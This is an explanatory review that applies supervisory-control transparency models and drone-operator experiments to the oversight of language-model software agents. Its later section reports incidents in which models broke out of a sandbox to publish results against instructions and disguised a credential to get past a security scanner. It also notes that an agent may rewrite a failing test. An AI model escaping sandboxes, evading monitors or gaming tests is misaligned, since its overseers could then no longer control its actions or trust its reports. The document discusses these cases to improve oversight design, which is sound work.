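# Applying supervisory-control transparency models to language-model software agents

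## Supervisory control, situation awareness and language-model agents

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, instead of doing the task directly. Airline pilots work this way with an autopilot, and so do military operators who direct several drones from one console. Software developers and office workers now supervise language-model agents in a similar way. In these programs, a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account.

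Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have spent decades on what an operator's screen should show about an automated system. They use "transparency" to mean how well a supervisor can see the system's state, reasoning, predictions and limits. Their models of transparency come from work on robots and vehicles, and may not fit a program that edits code or answers email.

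### Sheridan's five stages

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan bases the idea of supervisory control on an analogy with a person directing a human subordinate. The operator gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders. The machine reports its progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data if the operator asks for it. Researchers were originally interested in this approach partly because of the problems of controlling machines at a distance. A person who steers a robot arm in space through a delayed signal has to move, wait and look before moving again. In the 1960s, researchers found that they could avoid this problem by leaving the fast corrections to a computer at the far end. Sheridan adds that the machine need not be remote, and that one station can supervise many machines.

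Sheridan's framework divides the supervisor's work into five stages. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, starts from these stages and revises them. A drone search for a missing hiker can illustrate Sheridan's stages.

- **Plan.** The operator works out what the drone can do, then settles the goal, the constraints and the strategy: search the north valley, stay clear of the airfield, keep enough battery to return.
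- **Teach.** The operator turns the plan into instructions that the drone can execute, such as waypoints, an altitude and a battery level that triggers the flight home.
- **Monitor.** During the flight the operator watches position, battery and camera picture, and judges whether the search is going as intended.
- **Intervene.** Fog fills the valley, so the operator changes the route or takes the controls.
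- **Learn.** After the flight the operator goes over what happened. Perhaps the camera could not see through the trees from that height, and the next plan should start lower.

Two loops connect the stages. The inner loop runs from Intervene back to Teach, because changing a route means giving a new instruction. The outer loop runs from Intervene through Learn to Plan, so the operator can use experience from one mission to plan the next. A display matters most in Monitor and in the decision to intervene. Learn also depends on it, because an operator can learn only from what the system recorded.

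### Situation awareness and how supervisors lose it

To monitor well, a person needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in three levels, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in the surroundings, Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and Level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, retells Endsley's example of a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place (perception), works out what that formation implies about their objective (comprehension), and estimates how likely they are to attack (projection).

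The same three levels apply to the drone operator. The operator perceives that the battery is at 40 per cent and the headwind is rising, comprehends that the drone is using power faster than planned, and projects that it will not finish the last leg and still get home. An operator with every number on the screen can still fail to make that projection.

People who watch a machine do a task tend to lose situation awareness, which leaves them less able to notice trouble and take over than someone who had been doing the work. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, traces it to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. *System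 Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review of work on robots, describes complacency as trusting a system too much and, following Parasuraman and colleagues, defines it as an operator's failure to detect a failure of the automation.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information when they must step in. People do not reliably notice this loss. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. The same driver can experience both, because an autopilot frees drivers to look around but also makes it easier to stop looking. A supervisor's feeling of being well informed is therefore weak evidence that a display works.

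### The SAT model

Endsley's levels describe what is in the supervisor's head. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, turned them into a specification for what an agent should show. They worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and their concern was that operators sometimes doubted an agent's actions because they could not make out its status or the rationale behind its behaviour. The resulting Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, sorts the content of a display into three levels:

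- Level 1 covers the agent's current goal, its status and progress, and the actions that it is taking or proposes to take.
- Level 2 covers its reasons: the constraints it took into account, the risks, and the trade-offs between alternatives.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the predicted consequences of a plan and its chance of success.

The model also draws on an older framework that describes software agents through their beliefs, desires and intentions, and on an earlier finding from trust research that people need to understand an automated system's purpose, process and performance.

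Bhaskara describes a drone display that follows the model closely. Stowers and colleagues tested it in 2016 as part of IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project in which one operator manages many unmanned vehicles. The software offered the operator two plans for a mission. For a search that used an aircraft named Hawk and a ground vehicle named Panther, the content of the display, in paraphrase, was this:

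| SAT content | What the operator saw |
|---|---|
| Level 1: goals, status, actions | The basic plan, with the vehicles to send and their task |
| Level 2: reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft; Panther can avoid pedestrians; both suit a search in poor visibility. A panel showed how much weight the planner gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage |
| Level 3: projected outcomes | Hawk should arrive first and Panther should make good speed on the base road. The panel showed the projected success of each plan on the same four factors |
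| Uncertainty | The length of the search is unknown; the planner assumes a quick find |

The last row states that the length of the search is unknown and gives the planner's assumption, which is easy to overlook. An operator who reads only that the length is unknown learns that the plan might fail but has nothing to check. An operator who also reads the assumption can compare it with what they know. For example, if they have just heard on the radio that the missing man is hiding, they know at once that the plan rests on a bad guess.

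Level 2 has a similar use. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model from the same research programme, describes a hypothetical agent that plans around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, and can tell the agent to ignore it. If the display showed only the finished plan, the operator could not tell that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

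The SAT levels can be used separately, unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another. Bhaskara notes that Chen and colleagues did not think all three were always necessary. An operator with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its expected result. The model therefore works as a checklist of content, but it does not specify how much of that content to put on one screen. The experiments Bhaskara reviews gave no clear answer either.

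Researchers have put uncertainty in different places in the SAT model. Chen and colleagues put it in Level 3, because forecasts depend on things nobody knows precisely. In later experiments from the same programme, it was an extra layer on top of the three levels. One of these experiments used a ground robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Part of the uncertainty there concerned Level 1 information, what the robot had already detected, and the display drew a faint, wider field around the icon of a hazard whose exact location was in doubt. The National Academies committee reports a fuller scheme by Endsley and Jones, in which uncertainty enters at every step. Data may be missing or contradictory, the system may misclassify them, its projection may be off, and the chosen action may not bring the desired result even if everything before it was right. This scheme is the better guide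 for a designer, because a supervisor needs to catch confident forecasts based on doubtful sensor readings, so it makes sense to show uncertainty alongside all three SAT levels.

### Lyons's alternative, and transparency as against explanation

The main alternative to the SAT model was published a year earlier and is broader. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), written at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, divides transparency into what a robot should convey about itself and what it should convey about its awareness of the human.

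For robot-to-human transparency, Lyons describes four "models" that the person should acquire. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and general rules of conduct, including whether it might ever override an order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. For example, a search-and-rescue drone might hover over one spot for a long time. This makes sense to an operator who knows that the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but it looks like a fault to one who thinks that the drone is returning to base. The analytical model covers how the robot generally makes decisions. An operator who knows that the robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors can take more manual control when those sensors become unreliable. The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

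Robot-of-human transparency consists of a teamwork model, which shows who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has, and a human state model, which shows whether the system has detected that its operator is tired or overloaded.

Much of this overlaps with SAT, which focuses on why the agent is taking a particular action now. Lyons makes a useful addition by also wanting the supervisor to have standing knowledge of what the machine is for and how it generally decides. He expects much of that knowledge to come from training, which he names along with the interface as the two places where designers can build in transparency. The Army group later moved towards his ideas about teamwork, and its 2018 account of SAT adds two-way communication between person and agent.

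Endsley makes a further distinction, which applies across both models, between transparency and explainability. She uses transparency to mean real-time information in the interface about what the system is doing and is about to do. Explainability concerns the logic behind the system's outputs and is mostly retrospective. According to the abstract of her talk in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, transparency supports situation awareness, while explanation builds the mental model that a person brings to the next task. Endsley favours transparency in fast-moving situations because operators have no time to read explanations.

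This distinction is harder to apply to software agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee their agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the work afterwards. A reviewer with an hour to check a finished code change has time to read explanations, and may not have watched the agent work. A reason shown just before an action fits both categories, because it explains the action and also helps the developer decide what happens next.

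### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does this by running the model's tool calls. It also records those calls and enforces permissions. In everyday speech, "the agent" means the model and the harness together.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test is failing. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the session history. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which gives a tool's name and inputs in a fixed format that the harness can read. The first call might be to run the test suite. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again with the updated history. The model may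 then produce a call to open the file named in the error message. This cycle repeats, from a handful of times to several hundred, until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

The rules may require a person's consent for some calls, such as those that delete files or send a message. The harness then pauses before running the call and shows an approval prompt, where the person can allow or deny it. Many harnesses also let the person allow all later calls of the same kind, which reduces interruptions but removes the check on those calls.

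The supervisor reads the trace, the record of the agent's steps, during the run or afterwards. The trace has two kinds of author, although it looks like one continuous account on the screen.

| Item in a typical trace | Where it comes from | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and inputs | Model text, which the harness logs as it runs the call | The action that the harness attempted |
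| Time, output and error code | Harness or tool | What the tool returned |
| Differences between old and new files | Comparison software | What changed in those files |
| Approvals and refusals | Harness | What the person permitted |
| Plan or to-do list | Model text | What the model generated as a plan at that point |
| Reason given before a step | Model text | Possibly the cause of the step |
| Plain-language label on an approval prompt | Often model text | Possibly the effect of the command |
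| Closing summary | Model text | Possibly what happened |

An approval prompt might show the label "remove temporary files" above a command that deletes a whole project folder. The harness will run the command regardless of the label. If the model wrote the label, nothing guarantees that it matches the command, and a hurried person may read only the label.

An item's presence in the log does not make it true. The log may correctly record that all tests passed even though the model had rewritten the failing test a few steps earlier. A fetched web page may contain falsehoods, which the log reproduces exactly. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent's report comes back as a tool result, so model-written text appears in the trace where a supervisor expects machine data. Some products also replace the model's working notes with a shorter version generated by another model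 call.

The trace covers the levels of the SAT model unevenly. The harness can supply much of Level 1 from its own records, such as which tool is running, how long it has run, and which files have changed. Most current traces rely on the model's own text for reasons, projected outcomes and uncertainty.

### Where the comparison with drones may fail

That dependence leads to the most serious of three differences between a drone and a software agent. The SAT model rests on the assumption that the reasons on the screen are the agent's real reasons, which was fair in the Army's work. The supply robot's software ranked competing motives, such as saving time or saving resources, and the display showed the highest-ranked one. The IMPACT experiments used a simulated agent, so the researchers controlled the reasons it displayed. A language model's stated reason is itself generated text, so its faithfulness,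 the degree to which it matches what actually produced the behaviour, has to be tested. Fluent prose adds to the difficulty because, as Endsley argues, confident natural language removes the cues people normally use to judge reliability, such as the source of a claim or a conflict in the data.

Software agents also have an open-ended set of actions. An IMPACT operator chooses among "plays", templates such as a road reconnaissance with a given number of aircraft and ground vehicles. The supply robot moves forward, goes round an obstacle or seeks cover. Designers can draw an icon for each of these actions in advance, test whether operators recognise it, and estimate how much fuel or time the action is likely to use. An agent with a command line can compose commands that nobody has written before, and their effects may depend on files and accounts that the display does not cover, so designers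 cannot prepare an icon or a forecast for every command.

A drone operator normally has a course, a procedure and a defined role, but most people who start a software agent have none of these. Lyons assumed that operators would learn a robot's purpose and general logic before working with it, and he warned against relying on studies in which novices meet a robot only briefly. The difference in training is smaller in the laboratory evidence, because the IMPACT studies tested college students, although the project's interfaces were for trained military personnel. Even professional developers make limited use of the controls they have. Those in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* steered their agents mainly through prompts, although experienced colleagues thought that standing instructions did more for the quality of the work.

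## What experiments with drone and robot operators found

The SAT model lists the kinds of information a display could contain. Researchers tested which kinds help by building several versions of the same display, each with more information than the last, and comparing how well people supervised the same agent with each version. The Army group that devised the model did much of this work.

The most informative experiments measure separately how often people accept an agent's correct proposals and how often they reject its incorrect ones. A display that only made the agent more persuasive would raise correct acceptances but lower correct rejections. Accepting an incorrect proposal is a form of over-reliance, and it is the error a supervisor is there to prevent.

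### Choosing between an agent's two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants act as an operator directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice. The participant accepted Plan A or rejected it for Plan B. According to Bhaskara, before each mission participants watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered for the task. In three out of eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report made Plan A the wrong choice.

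Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the basic plan, such as searching one sector. Another added the agent's reasons. A text box covered speed, coverage, vehicle capabilities and the environment, and a wheel-shaped graphic showed each factor as a wedge of varying size and colour. The fullest display also marked the agent's uncertainty with transparent wedges and vehicle icons, and with a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

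| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the basic one, so subtracting the gains gives the first row. The last column averages the rates, weighted by the five right and three wrong recommendations in each set of eight. A participant who accepted every Plan A without reading it would have scored 62.5%, only slightly below the score of people with the basic display.

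Showing reasons improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Showing uncertainty made almost no difference to correct acceptances, but it raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points. Bhaskara suggests that it encouraged people to question the recommendation. Participants with the fullest display still accepted about one wrong plan in five.

The fuller displays did not measurably slow participants' decisions or increase their workload. The researchers assessed workload with both objective measures and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure and effort. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but their trust in its analysis of information stayed the same.

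### Displays of uncertainty

Results for showing uncertainty were less favourable in other experiments. In a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants watched the supply robot accompanying an infantry squad but did not have to approve its actions. The first of four displays showed the robot's status, the second added an icon for its reasons, and the third added one to three red blocks for the resources it expected to use. The fourth added faint blocks to show uncertainty, so one solid block beside one faint block meant resource use would be at least low and might be moderate.

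When the robot met an obstacle, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, measures what people know at that moment rather than how well informed they feel. Knowledge of the robot's status did not differ between displays. Participants who saw predicted outcomes did better on questions about the robot's reasons and what would happen next than those who saw reasons alone. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays.

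Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm an operator. The evidence for this is weak, because scores with the fullest display were not significantly worse than with any other display either. The task may also explain part of the difference from Mercado's result. Uncertainty about fog gives an operator a reason to reject a plan, but Selkowitz's participants had no plan to reject and instead had to answer questions about the robot. A faint block may make "What will it use?" harder to answer.

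The IMPACT project, whose display paired each uncertainty with the planner's assumption, produced a third pattern. The conference paper *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that when the interface showed uncertainty, usability appeared to fall, while performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose. Bhaskara adds that correct acceptances were highest with the display that included uncertainty, but that the published account lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the difference was significant. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), another summary of the Army programme, reports that adding uncertainty to the display did not increase trust further. A designer who chose between these displays by users' ratings could therefore discard information that helps users decide.

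### When more reasoning did harm

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest case of extra information making supervision worse. In a simulation, 60 participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle on a route through a city. Map icons marked possible dangers ahead, such as fog or a roadside bomb, and a commander sent messages saying whether a danger was real or had cleared. As the convoy approached a marked area, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions.

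Each participant did three missions of about half an hour, with six recommendations in each. Two of every six were wrong, so each person could accept up to six bad detours. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of three displays. The simplest showed only the recommended change of route. Another added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The fullest also showed the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour or six hours.

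On average, participants accepted 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations when the agent gave no reason, 1.14 when it gave a reason, and 2.65 when it gave a reason and the age of the report. Giving a reason cut over-reliance by about two thirds, but adding the report's age removed most of that gain. Reasons probably helped by showing people what to check. Someone who reads that a recommendation is meant to avoid fog can look for a message about fog and find that it has cleared.

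The report's age offered no such check. The researchers included it to make people weigh the quality of the information, but concluded that it created ambiguity and led participants to defer to the agent. A six-hour-old report of fog might be out of date or still accurate, and participants could not tell which from the display. The commander's message gave participants enough information to decide, yet many still followed the agent's recommendation.

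Showing the report's age seems to have done harm because people could not connect it to the choice they faced. Reviewers often attribute such results to information overload, but that explanation fits this experiment poorly. The fullest display added only a few characters, and overall workload scores did not rise significantly, although participants' ratings of effort did go up. It might therefore be better to explain what the report's age implies than to shorten the display, which would be the remedy for overload.

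Wright and colleagues also found that ratings of trust and usability were lowest with the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances. This response is sensible because the agent was wrong a third of the time, and people who can see its mistakes have reason to trust it less. The finding contradicts the assumption that a better display should make people trust the agent more.

The researchers used the commander's questions to test situation awareness. Participants who saw reasons wrongly accepted far fewer recommendations, but they did not score higher on comprehension, the level of situation awareness that reasons should support. The SAT model assumes that transparency improves decisions by improving situation awareness. In the convoy data, decisions improved without a measurable change in comprehension, so either the questions missed the relevant knowledge or the reasons helped more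 directly, by prompting participants to check one fact.

When participants saw the agent's reasons, those who scored well on a test of spatial ability, which involved mentally rotating cubes, chose better routes than low scorers. This advantage disappeared when participants also saw the age of the report.

In a second experiment, the researchers marked possible dangers on the proposed detour as well as on the original route. The agent's explanations then had little effect on over-reliance, probably because people could compare both routes on the map and needed the explanations less. Showing the age of the report was again associated with poorer performance and shorter decision times.

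An earlier study by Wright's group, also in Bhaskara's review, tested predictions instead of report ages. Participants chose among three routes for a team of soldiers, and a bar graph showed each route's predicted effect on the team's resources. In one experiment, people who saw the predictions used more fuel than people who saw only the reasons for each suggested route. Battery use did not differ, and a simpler experiment in the same study found no effect of the displays on resource use, so this is thin evidence against showing predictions.

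### What the wider evidence shows

Summaries of this work disagree on how consistent the results are. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency for Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that operators' performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara, who compared five early studies, found that giving operators the agent's reasons usually helped, but that adding further information had mixed results. The summaries disagree partly because they cover different studies. The Army group summarised its work on IMPACT and the supply robot, while Bhaskara also included the studies of the convoy and the soldiers' routes, where extra information had done harm.

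In the broadest review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) searched systematically for controlled experiments in safety-critical work and found 17. The overall trend favoured transparency, and they describe its effect on situation awareness and performance as promising, with no added mental workload. They limit this conclusion to people who respond to an agent's proposals or have a supervisory role, which excludes the tasks in their sample where people only monitored the system. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how closely designers had integrated the new information into the operator's main display.

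*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) reports one of the less favourable results, from a fast game. The 180 participants, recruited online, defended cities from missiles, some of which were heading for empty ground. They played with and without an agent that aimed for them and was right 80% of the time. Each group of 30 saw one of six visual aids, two for each SAT level. The study compared each participant's score with the agent to their own score without it.

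In sessions without the aiming agent, two aids at the same SAT level had opposite effects, so the level alone did not predict whether an aid would help. The researchers measured performance with a combined score from 0 to 1, which was higher when operators hit dangerous missiles and spared harmless ones. A Level 1 aid that numbered the missiles by priority raised this score by 0.05, while the other Level 1 aid, which marked threats with red triangles, lowered it by 0.04. Both Level 2 aids raised it by 0.04, and a Level 3 aid that drew the agent's planned path from target to target lowered it by 0.08. These figures suggest a different conclusion from the researchers' main finding, which was that Level 1 aids led to the best performance. Neither workload nor self-reported situation awareness differed significantly between the aids.

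Several differences in method could produce these conflicts, and nobody has varied them one at a time:

- Researchers added different content to their fuller displays. The display that Bhaskara classes as "high transparency" held uncertainty in Mercado's study, the age of a report in the convoy study and predicted outcomes in Selkowitz's, so the results do not trace the effect of "more" of any one thing.
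- Time to think varied greatly. The convoy simulation paused until the participant decided, while three new missiles appeared every four or five seconds in the game. Lines that show an agent's plan may help someone who can study them and get in the way of someone who cannot.
- Mercado's participants used all three displays and could compare them. Each participant in the convoy study saw only one, which may partly explain why trust rose in one study and fell in the other.
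- Groups were small. The convoy researchers calculated that 60 people gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect. A modest increase in workload or decision time could easily have escaped them, so "no added workload" means that they found no large increase.

The evidence is strongest for showing operators the reasons for a specific proposal. This reduced over-reliance in Mercado's study and in the first convoy experiment, but had little effect in the second, where the map already showed the dangers on both routes. The case for showing predictions and uncertainty depends much more on whether they bear on the operator's decision.

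### Conditions that these experiments shared

The experiments that favour transparency had five things in common: few options, a right answer that participants could work out, frequent errors by the agent, some preparation for the participants, and accurate reasons. Each of these makes displaying reasons more likely to help.

Participants usually chose between two plans or decided whether to accept one detour. An operator who doubted Plan A could identify and correct the error with one click by selecting Plan B. In an open-ended task, a supervisor who doubts an agent's work still has to decide what should replace it. The software also prompted participants when a decision was due, so they did not have to notice for themselves when to check during a long run. The success rates should be interpreted with these conditions in mind, since guessing between two plans is right half the time.

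Researchers could also score every decision because the right answer was known. Wright and colleagues state that participants in all three groups had enough information to route the convoy correctly without any suggestion from the agent. That information matters because a reason helps a supervisor find an error only if the supervisor has something to compare it with. For example, a supervisor who knows that the fog has cleared can tell that "dense fog" is a mistake, but to anyone else it is a good argument for the detour.

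The agents were wrong often enough to give participants reason to stay alert, three times in eight in Mercado's study and once in three for the convoy. Wright and colleagues note that consistently reliable systems encourage people to trust them too much, and Endsley's automation conundrum predicts the same problem. The error rate also affects how much a display helps. If only one proposal in a hundred were wrong and showing uncertainty still raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points, it would change the outcome of about one decision in 700. A supervisor who met so few errors might stop reading the display long before it made a difference.

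Participants in the convoy study trained for about an hour and a half, had to score 90% on tests of the icons and tasks, and could review the material if they fell short. The researchers dismissed two people who still could not pass. The results therefore describe people who had shown they could read the display, which removes one common cause of failure. Participants in the missile game had only a short tutorial and a description of their visual aid. Their results were less favourable, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to training alone.

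The most important condition in these experiments is where the agent's reasons came from and whether they were accurate. Mercado's agent could recommend the wrong plan, but the information supporting its recommendation was always accurate. According to Bhaskara, the researchers expected trust in the agent's analysis to stay level because of this accuracy. In the convoy study, the researchers wrote the reasons as short factual messages for each display. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) also used a simulated agent in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. The supply robot's display drew on its planner's own variables.

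Accurate reasons direct an operator's attention to where a proposal can fail. If RoboLeader had recommended a detour because of fog but displayed "heavy traffic", the participant would have looked for messages about traffic and found nothing wrong. A false reason could then do more harm than no reason, because the participant would have checked something and felt justified in accepting the detour. None of these experiments tested false reasons, which matters for language models because their stated reasons can be untrue. It may soon matter for drones too, since *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which language-model agents turn spoken or written commands into drone tasks for an operator to approve.

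## Working out what the supervisor of a software agent needs to know

In the drone and convoy experiments, the researchers chose in advance which decisions the operator would make. A designer who builds a display for real work has to first identify the operator's decisions, and then the facts each one requires. The SAT model gives only general headings for those facts, and they are the same for every job.

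### How analysts do this for operators

Human-factors analysts use a method called goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley describes in *Determining SA Requirements*. The analyst lists the operator's goals, then the decisions that lead to each goal, and then the information each decision requires.

Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, applied the method to docking at a difficult wharf on the Saint Lawrence river, at a right angle to the current. They drafted a breakdown of the manoeuvre with an expert, showed a video of a docking to eight licensed pilots, and interviewed each for one to two hours. The pilots also corrected the draft. The resulting tree had 8 main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 information requirements, of which 80 concerned perception, 26 comprehension and 10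 projection.

One branch of the tree covers the turn into the basin. The pilot has to perceive the wind, the current, the engine power and the ship's position and speed. Comprehension means knowing how far wind and current will push the ship, and how much its speed differs from the speed the pilot wants. The pilot then projects where the ship will be at the turn and how fast it will swing. A designer can use this branch to check whether the bridge displays provide each item.

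The method starts from goals, so the analyst doesn't have to record every movement of the helm. Pilots coming downstream use one of two strategies, but the goals and information requirements were similar for all eight pilots. The method depends on everyone knowing what the ship can do. When a machine chooses its own actions, the analyst also needs a list of the actions it might choose. The IMPACT project's mission templates provided such a list.

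The ship study also relied on experts. Its pilots averaged 13.9 years of experience, and the researchers warn that less experienced pilots may attend to different things. No one has supervised language-model agents for that long, so an analyst who interviews the agents' users will get a less settled account of the job.

### Actions that nobody listed

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, contrast language-model agents with older planning software, which had "enumerable action sets". They describe three sources of uncertainty. An agent's course of action develops during the run, as each result changes the next step. Its output is often hard to verify, and people may judge it as much on fitness for purpose as on correctness. The agent can also change between sessions, because the vendor updates the model, someone adds a tool, or stored memories alter what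 it focuses on.

This last kind of change complicates task analysis, because a list of what a coding agent tends to do may go out of date after a model update that the user never notices. Lou and colleagues' paper is a conceptual commentary with no experiment, but at least one well-documented incident supports their point about unforeseen paths.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work unattended for long periods. While working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results as a public pull request on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox meant to block outside access. Earlier models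 had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the result.

An analyst who listed the supervisor's decisions before this run would probably have left out whether the agent should publish on GitHub, because the instructions prohibited it and the sandbox was supposed to prevent it. But someone had written down the limit the model broke, and a check outside the sandbox on where data was going could have detected the breach even if no one had predicted the method.

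OpenAI also describes a run in which a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI argues that each step in such a run can look acceptable on its own. A supervisor who approves steps one at a time may therefore never face the more important decision of whether to let the whole series continue. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations and reports, without giving figures, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions.

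### Instructions that leave things out

The ship pilots agreed on what a good docking was, but users of software agents often don't fully describe what they want, and sometimes discover the rest when they see the result.

A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gave the example of asking an agent for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes exactly that, with the stop fixed in the code, but the developer wanted a general trip planner that lets the user set the length of a stop. The request left out a requirement that seemed obvious to the person who wrote it.

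When an agent meets a gap like this, it can ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of having noticed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify the behaviour of research agents. A supervisor can answer the question or check the assumption. If the agent does neither, the supervisor has nothing to check, and the finished work may look as complete as any other.

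Asking more questions would help the agent with some gaps in its instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous goals, context and constraints. It estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was missing or ambiguous, but would do little to reduce violations of constraints. The estimates also suggest that asking helps more when a goal is missing than when it is vague, perhaps because a vague goal already gives the agent an interpretation to work with.

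The agent also has to notice when its instructions leave something out. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with incomplete instructions, concludes that current agents lack robust ways to do this, or to judge when an answer is worth the interruption. A designer therefore cannot assume that the instructions were sufficient just because the agent asked no questions.

Even a careful plan leaves out some of what the user wants. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* explained that the agent guesses some of what his plan omits, and that he sees these guesses only when he reviews the result. Another often realised during review that he had left something out. Priorities can also change during the work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's calendar and email. The supervisor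 therefore needs to compare the result with both the instructions and what the user wants now.

### When developers supervise

These difficulties affect when supervision takes place. *The Work Behind Delegation* observed 19 experienced developers using their own coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers thought aloud while working and afterwards drew diagrams of how they supervised. The paper used this material to revise Sheridan's five stages into seven. The table compares the seven stages with Sheridan's five and with the four forms of oversight in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The matches in the last column are approximate.

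| Stage | What the developer does | Closest stage in Sheridan | Closest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, boundaries and success criteria, often with the agent's help | Plan and the first round of Teach | Co-planning; control beforehand |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Monitor | Real-time monitoring |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None | None |
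| Review | Compares the finished work with what was wanted | Part of Monitor | Review afterwards |
| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct the work | Intervene and later rounds of Teach | Review afterwards |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Intervene | Review afterwards |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in instruction files and other lasting resources | Learn | Control beforehand, for the next task |

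A developer writes the plan in ordinary language and the agent can act on it directly, so planning and the first round of teaching in Sheridan's model become one activity. After that, the developer teaches only by correcting the agent. Learning also changes, because the lesson goes into a file that the agent will read next time, as well as into the developer's memory.

The Wait stage has the clearest consequence for a display. Developers distinguished waiting from monitoring. While they waited, some planned another task and one watched YouTube. A developer who returns after waiting needs to know what has changed and whether anything requires attention, which a scrolling list of the latest commands does not make easy to see.

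The researchers then studied 102 Reddit threads that began between May and August 2026 and contained 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads they coded, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision: 366 on Review, 230 on Update Assets, 204 on Plan, and 147 on Monitor and Wait combined. About 72% of the passages therefore concerned planning, review or lasting resources, and 13% concerned the time when the agent was running. These figures measure what people discussed, which may differ from how they spent their time. A language model also helped select the threads, and the selection favoured those with the most passages about supervision.

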